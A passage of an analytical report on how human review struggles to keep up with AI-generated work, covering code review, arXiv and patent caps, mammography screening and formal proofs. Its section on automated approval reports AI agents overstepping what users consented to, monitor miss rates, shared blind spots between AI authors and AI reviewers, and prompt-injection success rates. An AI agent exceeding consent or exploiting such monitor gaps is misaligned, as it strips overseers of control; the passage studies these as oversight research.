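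The same thing could be happening at some of the 655 firms. If a firm lets its easiest changes through without review, the remaining reviews will take longer and involve more comments on average. That effect would not easily explain why reviewers asked for changes on almost twice the share of pull requests, if the share is of all pull requests, including unreviewed ones. At the company He and colleagues studied, AI-written pull requests went through no more rounds of revision than others. Still, many firms could have relaxed review without it showing in an average over hundreds of firms, and the best way to find them would be to measure how many changes nobody read.

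The difference may be partly explained by the company's target, which was the number of merged pull requests. Time spent waiting for review counted against that target, but missed faults did not. The company also used AI unusually heavily, and by the end about 90% of its pull requests carried the AI label. He and his colleagues consider it close to a best case for adoption, so its gains in output are probably larger than most firms could expect.

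Reduced human review did not cause a visible drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change, a common sign of a mistake, fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after merging an AI-written change. But the company may have used AI for safer work, and both measures miss outages and code that slowly becomes harder to maintain. Much of the earlier review may have caught little, AI reviewers may have caught what people had caught before, or the damage may take longer to appear than the study lasted.

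### Why reviewers are hard to share

In the November data, people who already knew the code did 82.8% of reviews. This suggests that review capacity depends on how many people understand each part of the software, not only on how many engineers a firm employs, although firms may simply prefer reviewers who know the code.

A variant of the running example shows the difference. Four reviewers at 12 minutes a check can handle 120 outputs a day, or 30 each. Suppose each knows a different part of the software, and 60 of the day's outputs concern the first part while 20 concern each of the others. The first reviewer checks 30 and leaves 30 waiting. The other three finish their 20 and have two hours free. If they help with the first part but need 20 minutes for each unfamiliar change, they can check 18 of the 30. Twelve are left over every day, although the team could check all 120 if every reviewer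 knew all the software.

The junior engineer in Chen and Stratton's interviews worked on a project where only one senior engineer could approve changes, and that person reviewed the junior's work about once a week. A request for revisions would add another week, however quickly an agent made them. In *The Code Review Bottleneck Is You*, a post on a personal blog, Danjou estimates that on most teams only one or two senior engineers are trusted to review certain areas. Danjou expects AI to make this worse, because more pull requests will go to the same people.

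DX, which publishes a newsletter on developer productivity, recommends choosing reviewers who know the code without always relying on the same few experts. These aims conflict until more people learn the code, which they do partly by writing it. He et al. cite research in which AI assistance weakened developers' understanding of their code.

### What engineers report

In two surveys, many respondents described code review as a bottleneck. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a November survey by LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers. Of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. CodeRabbit, which sponsored the survey, sells AI code review and benefits from that answer. In *On to the Next Bottleneck*, a survey by the investment firm Madrona, 57%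 said that bottlenecks had moved to the code review queue, and 49% named unclear requirements.

The second answer comes from CodeRabbit's chief executive, Harjot Gill, who told Kerner that product managers used to filter ideas before anyone wrote code, because engineers' time was expensive. Now that anyone can turn an idea into code, review is the only filter left. If so, reviewers are also deciding what the company should build, and that takes longer than looking for bugs.

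The respondents' experience falls somewhere between that of the Jellyfish firms and that of the company that thinned its review. 38% said review had slowed since their organisations adopted AI, while 25% said it had sped up. 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-written code before merging it. However, 58% said they understand the code's intent but not every detail, and another 11% said they mostly check that it runs and passes its tests. Only 26% were very confident that they understand AI-written changes as thoroughly as those written by people.

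Two-thirds of respondents also said that pull requests had become larger, as they had at the company He and colleagues studied. Chen and Stratton found no such change, so the respondents either work at different kinds of firms or remember the large pull requests best.

Almost half of respondents (47%) said their organisations rely on coding agents to review code that the same agents wrote. Manual review is still so common that many of these organisations must be using the agents' review in addition to a human one.

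The threshold model assumes that reviewers can tell risky drafts from safe ones, but 68% of survey respondents said that reviewers do not consistently know which changes need a closer look. The bottleneck predictions assume that managers see delay and cost more readily than missed errors. In the survey, 30% said their organisations track how much AI computing they use, while 22% said they track defects that reach users and 24% said they track no measures of code review.

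### The price of slow review

Chen and Stratton's November version ends with a simulation that runs to 2031. According to Woodruff, if review continues at its current pace, software output rises by 58% and then levels off. If review speeds up as fast as coding does, output rises by 341%. For a firm whose software output is worth $10 million a year today, those increases would bring it to about $16 million and $44 million a year, respectively.

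A company can pursue the extra $28 million from faster review in two ways. It can make changes smaller, improve its tests and give reviewers tools that help them understand code faster. Or it can approve more changes automatically and set targets for how quickly they merge. Woodruff notes that both would look the same on a manager's dashboard, because both shorten the time to approval. The second is easier to start, and the faults it misses appear later. The simulation therefore gives managers a reason to relax review, even at firms that have so far made it stricter.

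Other research also suggests that faster coding has limited value if the rest of people's work stays the same. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied developers on GitHub and estimated an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means neither replaces the other well. In the standard formula with equal weights, doubling AI effort while human effort stays fixed raises output by 21%, and even unlimited AI effort raises it by only 26%. Human effort here includes every human task between writing code and releasing it, so review is only part of the limit.

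MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity*, an article about the same research, reports that AI tools raised coding activity by up to 180%, the number of projects by 50% and the number of releases by 30%. The releases did not attract more users, however. Four app marketplaces had moderately more new apps but no increase in total use. The $28 million figure depends on each additional piece of software being worth as much as the firm's existing work. If much of it goes unused, speeding up review is worth far less, and a reviewer who asks whether a change should be in the product at all may be saving the company money.

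## Can organisations hire enough reviewers or limit what reaches them?

When reviewers fall behind, an organisation can keep its checks as thorough as before by finding more reviewer time or sending reviewers less work. The firms Chen and Stratton studied mostly found more time, by having engineers spend less of it writing code and more reviewing it. This works only until the engineers have no writing time left to give up. How long either response lasts depends on how fast the work grows.

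### Hiring against compound growth

Naito assumes that the review load, V × L, grows by a fixed percentage each year, while review capacity grows by a fixed amount because an organisation can recruit and train only so many people at a time. If the number of outputs rises by 20% a year and the time needed to check each one rises by 8%, the load rises by about 30%. On these assumptions, the load always overtakes capacity eventually, however much spare time the reviewers have at the start.

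Suppose an AI system produces 60 outputs a day and four reviewers can check 30 each, so they are busy half the time. Output grows by 30% a year, and the organisation hires one reviewer a year:

| Year | Outputs per day | Reviewers needed | Reviewers employed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 2.0 | 4 |
| 2 | 101 | 3.4 | 6 |
| 4 | 171 | 5.7 | 8 |
| 6 | 290 | 9.7 | 10 |
| 8 | 489 | 16.3 | 12 |
| 10 | 827 | 27.6 | 14 |

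The load overtakes the team after about 6.2 years. To keep up from then on, the organisation would have to hire three reviewers in the next year and four in the year after. In Naito's proposition, the date t solves this equation:

(1 + g)^t = s(1 + at)

Here g is the annual growth of the load, s is initial capacity divided by initial load, and a is the capacity added each year as a share of initial capacity. In the example, g is 0.3, s is 2 and a is 0.25.

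Without hiring, a is zero and the time left is ln(s)/ln(1 + g), or 2.6 years in the example. Doubling capacity adds ln(2)/ln(1.3), or another 2.6 years, whether the team grows from four people to eight or from 40 to 80. Even a permanent 95% cut in the load would add only 11.4 years.

Lowering the growth rate multiplies the time left instead of adding to it. Whether that buys more depends on how busy the reviewers already are:

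| Utilisation now | Years left at 30% growth | If capacity doubles | If growth falls to 15% | If growth falls to 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.9 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 4.6 |
| 50% | 2.6 | 5.3 | 5.0 | 14.2 |
| 20% | 6.1 | 8.8 | 11.5 | 33.0 |

Doubling the capacity of a team at 80% utilisation postpones overload for longer than halving the growth rate of its workload would. Slower growth alone doesn't relieve a team that is already overloaded, but it makes the capacity added by each later hire last longer. When the workload grows 15% a year, doubling capacity postpones overload by five years. If the workload stops growing, a team with spare capacity never runs out of it.

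### When hiring can keep up

If review capacity also grows exponentially, the load overtakes it only if the load grows faster. But it is hard to expand a staff of trained experts that quickly. The FDA's drug centre grew by only about 3.5% a year between 1981 and 2005, even though it had company fees to pay for reviewers from 1992. A fee for each submission would make the hiring budget grow with the load, but it can't shorten the years it takes to train a specialist.

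The proposition also fails if the organisation controls its own volume. Naito's example is a hospital where a fixed medical staff uses AI for diagnosis, and the amount of work depends on a caseload that the hospital manages. A company running its own AI agents seems to be in the same position, since it can tell them to produce less. The proposition is meant for institutions such as patent offices and journals, which must deal with whatever outsiders send them.

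Naito calls the model uncalibrated, and nobody has measured whether the time needed per item is growing. The evidence on volume is better. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) gives monthly figures for arXiv, where researchers post papers before peer review. arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Submissions grew about 10% a year over the first eight years and 40% a year over the last two. Doubling the number of moderators would have kept pace with submissions for seven and a half years at the earlier rate, but would do so for only two years at the recent one.

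Growth of 40% a year can't last indefinitely either, because arXiv would be receiving about 34 million papers a month by 2046. In practice, reviewers could still run out of time before growth slows, and the proposition can't be used to predict whether they will.

### Caps, fees, waits and smaller submissions

Goldratt's drum-buffer-rope limits the work that an organisation creates for itself. An institution that takes work from outsiders also has to decide whose work to admit. Judging the content would use the reviewer time it is trying to save, so Naito's proposal, Flow-by-Flow, uses counts to decide what to admit.

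It first estimates how much work a submission will cause. For a patent application, it divides the number of claims (the numbered statements of what the patent would cover), pages and cited references by the median for the field. It raises any ratio below one to one, then multiplies the three ratios. An application at twice the median on all three scores 8. One with ten times the median number of claims and a fifth of the median pages and references scores 10. Without the floor at one, that application would score 0.4, which would imply less work than a typical application.

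Next, the institution caps the hours its reviewers spend, for example at 100 a week, and carries unfinished work over. Reviewers can still check each submission thoroughly when its score is wrong, because a heavy submission takes more of the 100 hours. However, the cap doesn't keep the queue short. If demand grows by 30% a year and the cap stays the same, an institution that starts at full capacity can admit only half of what it receives after 2.6 years, and 7% after ten.

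People who exceed their allowance, or whose submission scores above a threshold, can still submit, but they have to wait first. In Naito's illustration, they wait at an office that checks their identity, and the wait is two hours multiplied by the ratio of their score to the threshold. A score of eight times the threshold means a 16-hour wait. Someone who generates 100,000 such drafts would have to wait 100,000 separate times.

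If waiting time is valued at 30 an hour in any currency, a four-hour wait costs 120. That deters a speculative filing with an expected value of 50, but a filing worth 10,000 would go ahead unless the wait exceeded 333 hours. Naito does not recommend waiting rooms, but uses them to prove that a limit can work without judging content, using reviewers' time, selling access for money or letting one payment clear many submissions.

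Patent offices already use fees to limit what applicants submit. The European Patent Office charges for each claim beyond the fifteenth and each page beyond the thirty-fifth. Research that Naito cites found that after the office introduced new claims fees in 2008, applicants filed fewer claims but kept the same breadth of protection. Where offices charge for extra claims but almost nothing for extra length, applications have grown longer for two decades. Fees can also pay for reviewers, but a fee high enough to restrain a large company would shut out many individuals.

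Smaller submissions take less time each to check, but they can increase the total load. If someone splits a 12-minute output into two parts that take seven minutes each, the load rises to 14 minutes. A limit on the number of submissions rewards people for packing more into each one. AI makes it easy to split or merge submissions, which is why Naito's score combines several counts.

Naito also compared the proposal with hiring alone in 100,000 simulations with randomly drawn parameters. The median year of overload was the fifth with hiring alone and the eighth with the proposal. The proposal outlasted hiring in most draws only if applicants took more than about six years to learn to defeat the score. When the time per item did not grow, limiting submissions was enough to prevent overload for all 30 simulated years. These results apply to the parameter ranges Naito assumed. The simulated limit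 also holds total volume to twice its initial level, which a limit per person would do only if the number of people stopped growing.

### What happened at arXiv

Volunteer moderators at arXiv check whether papers are suitable to post, but don't peer-review them. As submissions grew, arXiv restricted them in several steps. On 31 October, it announced in *Attention Authors* (2025) that its computer science section would take review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference had peer-reviewed and accepted them. Authors have to supply proof of acceptance, according to The Decoder. 404 Media quotes arXiv's complaint that the section was receiving papers that were "little more than annotated bibliographies". The rule saves arXiv's moderators time partly by relying on unpaid reviewers at journals and conferences, who also have queues of papers to review.

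From 21 January 2026, arXiv required first-time submitters to get an endorsement from an established arXiv author in their field (Library Learning Space, 2026). An email address from a reputable institution had previously been enough. Submissions kept growing. arXiv's rejection rate rose, and CERN Courier reports that the number of papers held for closer review rose even faster. September's 40,363 submissions led to almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators.

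On 1 October 2026, arXiv limited each submitter to two new papers per calendar month across all fields, and kept its limit of three active submissions at a time. Rejected papers, which also take up moderators' time, count towards the two. 闻乐 (2026), writing for a Chinese technology outlet, notes that arXiv also complained of "salami papers", in which authors slice one piece of research into several. A monthly limit makes slicing less attractive. Boboris calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI.

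Submissions rose to a record 42,152 in October, the limit's first month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That was 4% more than in September. One month is too short to judge the limit, and the total might have been higher without it. But the limit restricts only people who would have submitted three or more papers, and each new submitter gets their own allowance. About 21,000 people submitting two papers each could produce October's total. Moderators' time per paper would be a better measure of the limit's success, but arXiv has not published figures for it.

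SocArXiv, a smaller server for the social sciences, limited submissions by topic. Its director, Cohen (2026), writes that it stopped taking most papers about AI for about three months from November 2025, to relieve its moderators and give a committee time to write a policy. Moderators still had to judge the content of some papers, because they let through some empirical studies of AI in society case by case.

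### Patent filings and open-source software

Japan received 82,188 patent applications in December 2025, up from 30,507 in November, according to the Japan Patent Office's *Preliminary Statistical Data on Filing Applications and Requests* (2026). The rise over December 2024 accounts for all of the year's 17% increase. Jones Day's *Japan Patent Office Publishes Its Yearly Status Report for 2026* (2026) calls the surge unusual. Naito reports that the Japanese trade press linked it to AI-assisted drafting, but the office's figures don't show how applicants wrote their applications.

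The surge did not reach examiners immediately, because in Japan an examiner takes up an application only after someone requests examination, which can be up to three years after filing. Requests in December came to 19,914, only 6% more than a year earlier. A request costs 138,000 yen plus 4,000 yen per claim, so an applicant with ten claims pays 178,000 yen. At that rate, requesting examination of the roughly 51,600 extra applications would cost about 9 billion yen. Applicants may well abandon many of them instead, in which case the fee will have limited how many reach examiners. If they don't, examiners face a surge by the end of 2028.

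Volunteers who maintain open-source software, which anyone may use and propose changes to, have no such fee to protect them. *The Final Bottleneck* (Ronacher, 2026) describes two projects that responded differently. OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, had more than 2,500 open pull requests, or proposed changes. Pi, a coding agent, automatically closes pull requests from people its maintainers don't already trust, and sometimes takes a "vacation" from outside contributions. Ronacher argues that a longer queue only postpones the problem, because pull requests go stale and contributors may lose interest. There are no figures on whether Pi's rule improved its reviews or how many good contributions it turned away.

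### Objections to limiting submissions

Limits can be unfair to newcomers. Pi's rule and arXiv's endorsement requirement both favour people with connections, and a capable outsider has no record to show. A monthly allowance is fairer in this respect because it is the same for a student and a professor. Naito adds that overload also hurts newcomers, because hurried reviewers fall back on an author's reputation or employer. This is a good argument for equal allowances but a weak one for rules that themselves depend on reputation.

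Waiting in person would create a different inequality. It would be hardest for disabled people, those who live far from an office and those who can't spare the time, while a rich applicant could pay others to wait. Naito proposes exemptions for hardship but accepts that these would only reduce the problem.

Limits also delay good work. Avasthi (2026) objects that arXiv has made the pace of science depend on the time its moderators can spare, although researchers using AI can now go from a question to a result in days. Naito replies that the right to submit doesn't include a right to immediate processing, and that under overload people wait anyway or receive a careless review. In Flow-by-Flow, a submission keeps its filing date while it waits, so an inventor would not lose priority to a rival. arXiv's limit doesn't protect researchers in this way, because someone with a third paper in October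 can't submit it there until November. Courts would find a cap even harder to impose, because access to them is a right and some cases can't wait.

People can also evade a limit. The science blogger telescoper (2026) points out that arXiv's limit applies only to the person submitting a paper, and expects members of large collaborations to take turns submitting. Five co-authors could post ten joint papers a month this way. Naito considers verified identity essential because one person could otherwise open several accounts. But verification would not stop real co-authors from sharing their allowances. Counting each paper against all its authors would prevent this, though it would also penalise people who contribute a little to many projects.

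Applicants may also challenge a limit in court. In 2007 the US patent office adopted a rule that limited each application to 25 claims, at most five of them independent, unless the applicant met extra requirements. Applicants sued, and the office withdrew the rule in 2009.

### Who has a reason to set a cap

arXiv earns nothing from an extra paper, and its moderators are volunteers who can leave. For an open-source maintainer, too, an unwanted pull request is a cost with no income attached. Each can turn work away without losing money. A journal that lives on subscriptions is in a similar position, but one that charges authors for every article it publishes has a financial reason to accept more.

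A company that sells its AI system's output loses income when it caps that output. In the running example, a cap of 90 outputs a day means giving up 30 a day. As calculated earlier, a company that can't hire does better with the cap than with nine-minute checks only if a released fault costs it more than $800. If customers bear four-fifths of the harm, the company does better with the cap only if a fault does more than $4,000 of damage. When faults do between $800 and $4,000 of damage, the cap is better overall, but the company does better with the shorter checks.

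The cap costs less if the company can drop its least valuable work. If the 30 outputs are worth $5 each instead of $40, a fault needs to cost the company only $100 for the cap to save money. Much of the extra software that AI produces may be low-value, since the additional releases in Demirer and colleagues' data attracted no more users. But managers have to identify the low-value requests, and they won't try if they are rewarded for volume. The company that He and colleagues studied set a target for merged pull requests instead of a cap.

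Such a company could limit what reaches its reviewers more easily than arXiv can, because it can start fewer agents and has no outsiders to treat fairly or identities to verify. Yet Ronacher sees the same overload in companies as in open-source projects, and people keep telling him privately that they don't know how to keep up with a pace they set themselves.

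## How well do automated checks replace human approval?

A company can let software approve some of its AI system's output instead of hiring more reviewers or limiting that output. This shortens the queue at once and usually costs less than hiring. The risk depends on how many errors the software misses that a person would have caught. Few organisations know this number, because finding it means testing the software and human reviewers on the same errors.

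### Ways to reduce human approval

Coding agents provide the clearest examples because they ask for approval so often. By default, Anthropic's Claude Code used to wait for the user's approval before running a command or changing a file. In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for individual and team plans. In this mode, an AI classifier decides whether a risky command may run.

Most actions never reach the classifier, because Anthropic has approved them in advance. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that reading files can't change anything and version control can undo edits inside the project folder, so both go ahead unchecked. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5% of active command-line users had by June 2026 written a rule of their own that let some commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allowed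 any program in a language such as Python, which in practice allows almost anything, so auto mode ignores rules that broad.

Other methods leave people a different share of the work:

| Method | What a person still reads | How an error gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-approved list | Anything not on the list | The list allows more than its author realised |
| Risk score | Items that score above a limit | The error looks low-risk |
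| Sampling | A random share, usually afterwards | The error is not in the sample |
| AI reviewer | Items the reviewer blocks or refers | The reviewer misses what the author missed |
| No approval | Nothing, until something goes wrong | Nobody looks for it |

An organisation can choose and combine these methods regardless of how capable the system is. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) argues that an agent's autonomy is a design decision, not an inevitable result of its capability. For example, a company can limit a very capable agent to a short list of permitted actions.

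### The arithmetic of two checks

Suppose a person and an automated check each miss 20% of errors. If their misses are independent, the second check misses 20% of what the first missed, so 4% of errors get past both. If they tend to miss the same errors, and the second check misses 60% of what the first missed, 12% get past both. With only one of the two checks, 20% get past.

For 100 errors, the two cases look like this:

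| | Independent misses | Shared blind spots |
|---|---|---|
| Both checks catch it | 64 | 72 |
| Only the person catches it | 16 | 8 |
| Only the automated check catches it | 16 | 8 |
| Neither catches it | 4 | 12 |

Each check catches 80 errors in both columns, so a manager who measured the checks separately could not tell a pair that lets through 4 errors from a pair that lets through 12. In the running example, with six faulty outputs a day and 21 working days a month, the first pair would let through about 5 faults a month, the second about 15, and a single check about 25.

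Removing the reviewer lets 16 more errors through in the first column and 8 more in the second. An automated check that misses the same errors as the reviewer adds little to human review, but the same overlap means that fewer extra errors get through if the organisation then stops using the reviewer.

### Why an AI reviewer may share the author's blind spots

An AI author can correct the errors it recognises before submitting its work, so most of the remaining errors are ones it did not recognise. A reviewer built on the same model learned from the same data and may miss them too. It may also misread an ambiguous request in the same way, or accept the author's explanation of an odd step. Even so, nearly half the respondents to the LeadDev survey said their organisations rely on agents to review code that the same agents wrote.

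Tests that use planted errors can therefore make such a reviewer look better than it is. Suppose it catches 80% of the errors that engineers plant but only 40% of those the AI author makes. Of the 126 faulty outputs in a month, a manager relying on the test would expect 25 to get through, but 76 would.

Adding AI reviewers helps only up to a point. If no AI reviewer can recognise 10% of errors, and each reviewer independently misses 20% of the rest, one reviewer lets through 28% of all errors, two let through 13.6%, and three let through 10.7%. However many reviewers the company adds, that 10% still gets through, and only a different kind of check can catch it.

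Anthropic tried to make auto mode's classifier more independent by limiting its input to the user's messages and the agent's commands. This leaves out the agent's explanations, which might lead it to classify a command as safe, and the files and web pages the agent has read. When Anthropic included that material, the classifier did worse on a set of real incidents. The agent's framing may have misled it, or the longer transcript may simply have been harder to process. The restriction also means the classifier can't determine whether an agent looked up the number of the job it is about to cancel or made it up.

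Delegation between agents creates another shared blind spot. If one agent passes part of a task to a second, the classifier monitoring the second agent treats the first agent's instructions as the user's, so anything they call for looks authorised. Auto mode therefore also checks the instructions when the first agent delegates, while the classifier can still compare them with the user's request.

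### Permission prompts in coding agents

Users approved 93% of permission prompts according to Anthropic's first account of auto mode, and 97% according to its August 2026 account. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many people click without reading. The approval rate alone can't establish that, since a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of commands if 97% were harmless. Users also rejected 39% of the agent's plans, so they don't approve every kind of request as readily. But plans may be easier to judge than commands, and people may reject a safe plan because they dislike it.

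People also change how they supervise an agent as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. For users at 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users.

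Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. This is plausible, but users most often interrupted to supply technical context or corrections (32%) or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Those interruptions don't show that people would notice a dangerous command. People who distrusted the agent may also have stopped using it long before their 750th session.

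Anthropic's August account describes an experiment that tested whether people notice dangerous commands. Each of 1,053 paid testers worked on code in a test environment. Partway through, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it. Testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, and auto mode blocked 89%. Testers caught about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

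Anthropic also reports how often one check caught what the other missed, which gives the full breakdown:

| | Tester rejected | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 |

With both checks in place, 110 commands (10.4%) would get through. Without the tester, 116 (11.0%) would get through, and without the classifier, 910 (86.4%) would. The testers caught six of the 116 commands the classifier allowed. Given their overall catch rate, they would have caught about 16 if their misses had been independent of the classifier's, so some commands were probably hard for both to recognise.

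These testers had little reason to be careful, because a deleted database would not have affected them. An engineer working on a company's live systems might catch far more. If a careful engineer caught 80% of dangerous commands, independently of the classifier, the two together would miss only 2.2%. But reviewing 200 prompts a day at 30 seconds each would take that engineer 100 minutes.

Evidence from real use points the same way but is harder to interpret. Anthropic re-examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. In 6.3% of those with manual approval, the agent did serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, and an AI model graded the harm. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so if the safety systems flag harmless sessions more readily in auto mode, its percentage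 would be lower even if it caused as much harm.

The classifier's own miss rate varies with the test:

| Dangerous actions in the test | Share the classifier missed |
|---|---|
| 52 real cases in which an agent overstepped | 17% |
| 1,053 commands from the experiment with testers | 11% |
| Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company | 12%, then 7% after improvements |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 5.7% |

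The 52 real cases are the most realistic test, but there are so few that the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic took them from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so they leave out actions nobody noticed. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a pull request has not agreed to let it overwrite the code's history.

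Anthropic accepted some of these misses in return for fewer interruptions, just as a reviewer with a long queue accepts more errors to reduce delay. The classifier's fast first stage missed 6.6% of the real cases and blocked 8.5% of harmless commands. A slower second stage re-examines the blocked commands, which cuts false alarms to 0.4% but raises misses to 17%. If ten commands in 10,000 are dangerous, the second stage avoids about 810 false alarms and lets through about one more dangerous command.

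Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside tester, to measure prompt injection, in which an attacker hides text in a web page or file to redirect an agent. None of 720 attacks succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time without auto mode, so the classifier had almost no successful attacks to prevent. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are more informative about automated review. Attacks succeeded 19% of the time when the model had full access and 5.8% of the time when OpenAI's automatic reviewer was on, a reduction of about 70%. OpenAI has since updated that reviewer.

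### A codebase that people need not read

An OpenAI team made human code review optional. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes how three engineers, later seven, built a product without writing any code by hand. In five months, OpenAI's Codex agents wrote about a million lines of code and the team merged about 1,500 pull requests. An agent reviews its own change, asks other agents to review it, and revises it until they all approve. Automated rules also enforce the code's structure, such as which parts may depend on which others.

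Few checks can block a change from merging. Lopopolo argues that when agents produce far more than people can read, "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". The team could hardly have read every line. If an engineer can properly review 400 lines an hour, reviewing a million lines would take 2,500 hours, which is nearly all the working time of three engineers over five months.

The people who tested whether the product worked then became the bottleneck, so the team gave agents the means to test it themselves. An agent can start its own copy of the product, operate it in a browser, read its logs, and record one video of a bug and another of the fix.

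The engineers later had to fix some of the problems that review would have caught. They used to spend every Friday, a fifth of their week, cleaning up what they called "AI slop". They then wrote their standards down as rules and had agents look for violations and propose fixes, most of which a person can review in less than a minute. This fits the prediction that relaxing review moves the bottleneck to a later stage, although the team also automated much of the repair.

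The account shows that a small team can ship a working product this way, but it gives no defect rate. The product had hundreds of users inside OpenAI and some outside testers, so an error probably did much less harm than it would at a bank. Lopopolo says the team doesn't yet know whether the code will stay coherent over several years. OpenAI also sells Codex, so it has an interest in the method's success.

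### Mammograms with one radiologist instead of two

The best evidence on automation comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden. European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram, which creates a bottleneck where radiologists are scarce. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard procedure or to AI-supported screening. In the AI group, software scored the risk of each mammogram and sent low-risk ones to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two. It also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

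Interim results showed 44% less reading work. If every mammogram in the AI group got one or two readings, this means that only about 12% got two. The full results compare what each procedure caught and missed:

| | AI-supported screening | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found in the two years after a clear result | 82 | 93 |
| Share of these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
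| Women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Cancers that appear after a clear screening result are the closest measure of what screening missed. The AI group had 12% fewer of these cancers, but this could be due to chance, since the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial ruled out an increase of more than 20%, which is what Gommers and colleagues had designed it to test.

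The rise from 73.8% to 80.5% is harder to interpret. Radiologists in the AI group found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer appeared later. The other 65 may include slow-growing cancers that would have been found at a later screening or would never have caused harm. The trial therefore gives strong evidence that nearly halving the reading workload did not make screening much worse, but weaker evidence that AI support saves lives.

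In the trial, a radiologist still read every mammogram. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) quotes Gommers as saying the study does not support replacing health professionals with AI. The trial used only one AI system and one type of mammography machine, and its radiologists were moderately to highly experienced. Less experienced radiologists might rely more on the software's marks and miss cancers it doesn't mark.

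### Relaxing review in stages

Nolla Health's acne pilot in Utah reduces human approval in stages. According to Bruce, a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, then reviews decisions after the fact up to the 500th patient. After that, a physician checks a weekly sample.

The early stages give only a rough estimate of the error rate. If a physician finds no errors in 100 prescriptions, the true rate is probably below 3%, with 95% confidence. After 500 without an error, it is probably below 0.6%. These figures assume that the physician catches every error and that later patients resemble the first ones. The system can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin, so even a 3% error rate would do less harm than with stronger drugs.

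Nolla has a strong financial reason to relax review. Its service starts at $4.99 a month. If a physician's time costs $150 an hour, a five-minute check costs $12.50, or two and a half months of fees. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) limits how far Nolla can act on that incentive. The company has to follow the safety protocol in its proposal, and any change needs a written amendment signed by all the parties.

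The agreement also bars Nolla from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for harm from the system's outputs. Liability gives the company more reason to check them, but only if injured patients can identify an error and bring a claim.

Utah has been slower to relax human review in its other pilot, in which Doctronic's AI system renews prescriptions. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that doctors were still involved after the results for the first five months came out in May. The system generally agreed with physicians, but the sample was small and the physicians worked for Doctronic. The state has begun an independent review. Gizmodo cites an earlier figure of 99.2% agreement with clinicians, or eight disagreements in every 1,000 decisions. That figure counts an error as agreement if the clinicians made it too.

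### Proofs that nobody has to read

Some checks need almost no human reading because a machine can establish that the result is correct. One example is checking a formal proof, which is a chain of small logical steps. A simple program called a proof checker confirms that each step follows from the ones before it. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, October 2026) describes a project with Theorem, a company that specialises in such proofs, in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries.

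The libraries belong to Google's OSS-Fuzz project, which looks for crashes by feeding software huge numbers of unusual inputs. Such tests can cover only the inputs they try. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that the program will finish normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, for every input below 64 megabytes at 239 places where the tests feed data in. Claude also found bugs that had escaped detection for years.

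The proofs described in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) would take one person about 225 years of full-time work to read at 400 lines an hour. Nobody needs to read them, because the proof checker rejects an invalid step however convincing it looks. The checker applies fixed rules, so there is no reason to expect it to share the AI author's blind spots.

People still have to decide what to prove, because a payment program that never crashes can still send money to the wrong account. If a third of a program's faults cause crashes, proving that it can't crash rules out only that third. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) similarly notes that logic bugs, in which software breaks an unstated rule about how it should behave, rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect.

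The proofs also depend on a model of the processor and operating system, and they could be valid for the model but wrong for a real computer. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs get easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to writing the specification and choosing the right model and assumptions. They work for a company that sells this expertise, but their argument follows from the fact that a proof only shows that code meets its specification under the stated assumptions. Reviewers would read the statement of what Claude proved instead of reading the code. The statement is much shorter than the code, but reviewing it takes a rarer skill.

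### Should a person approve each action?

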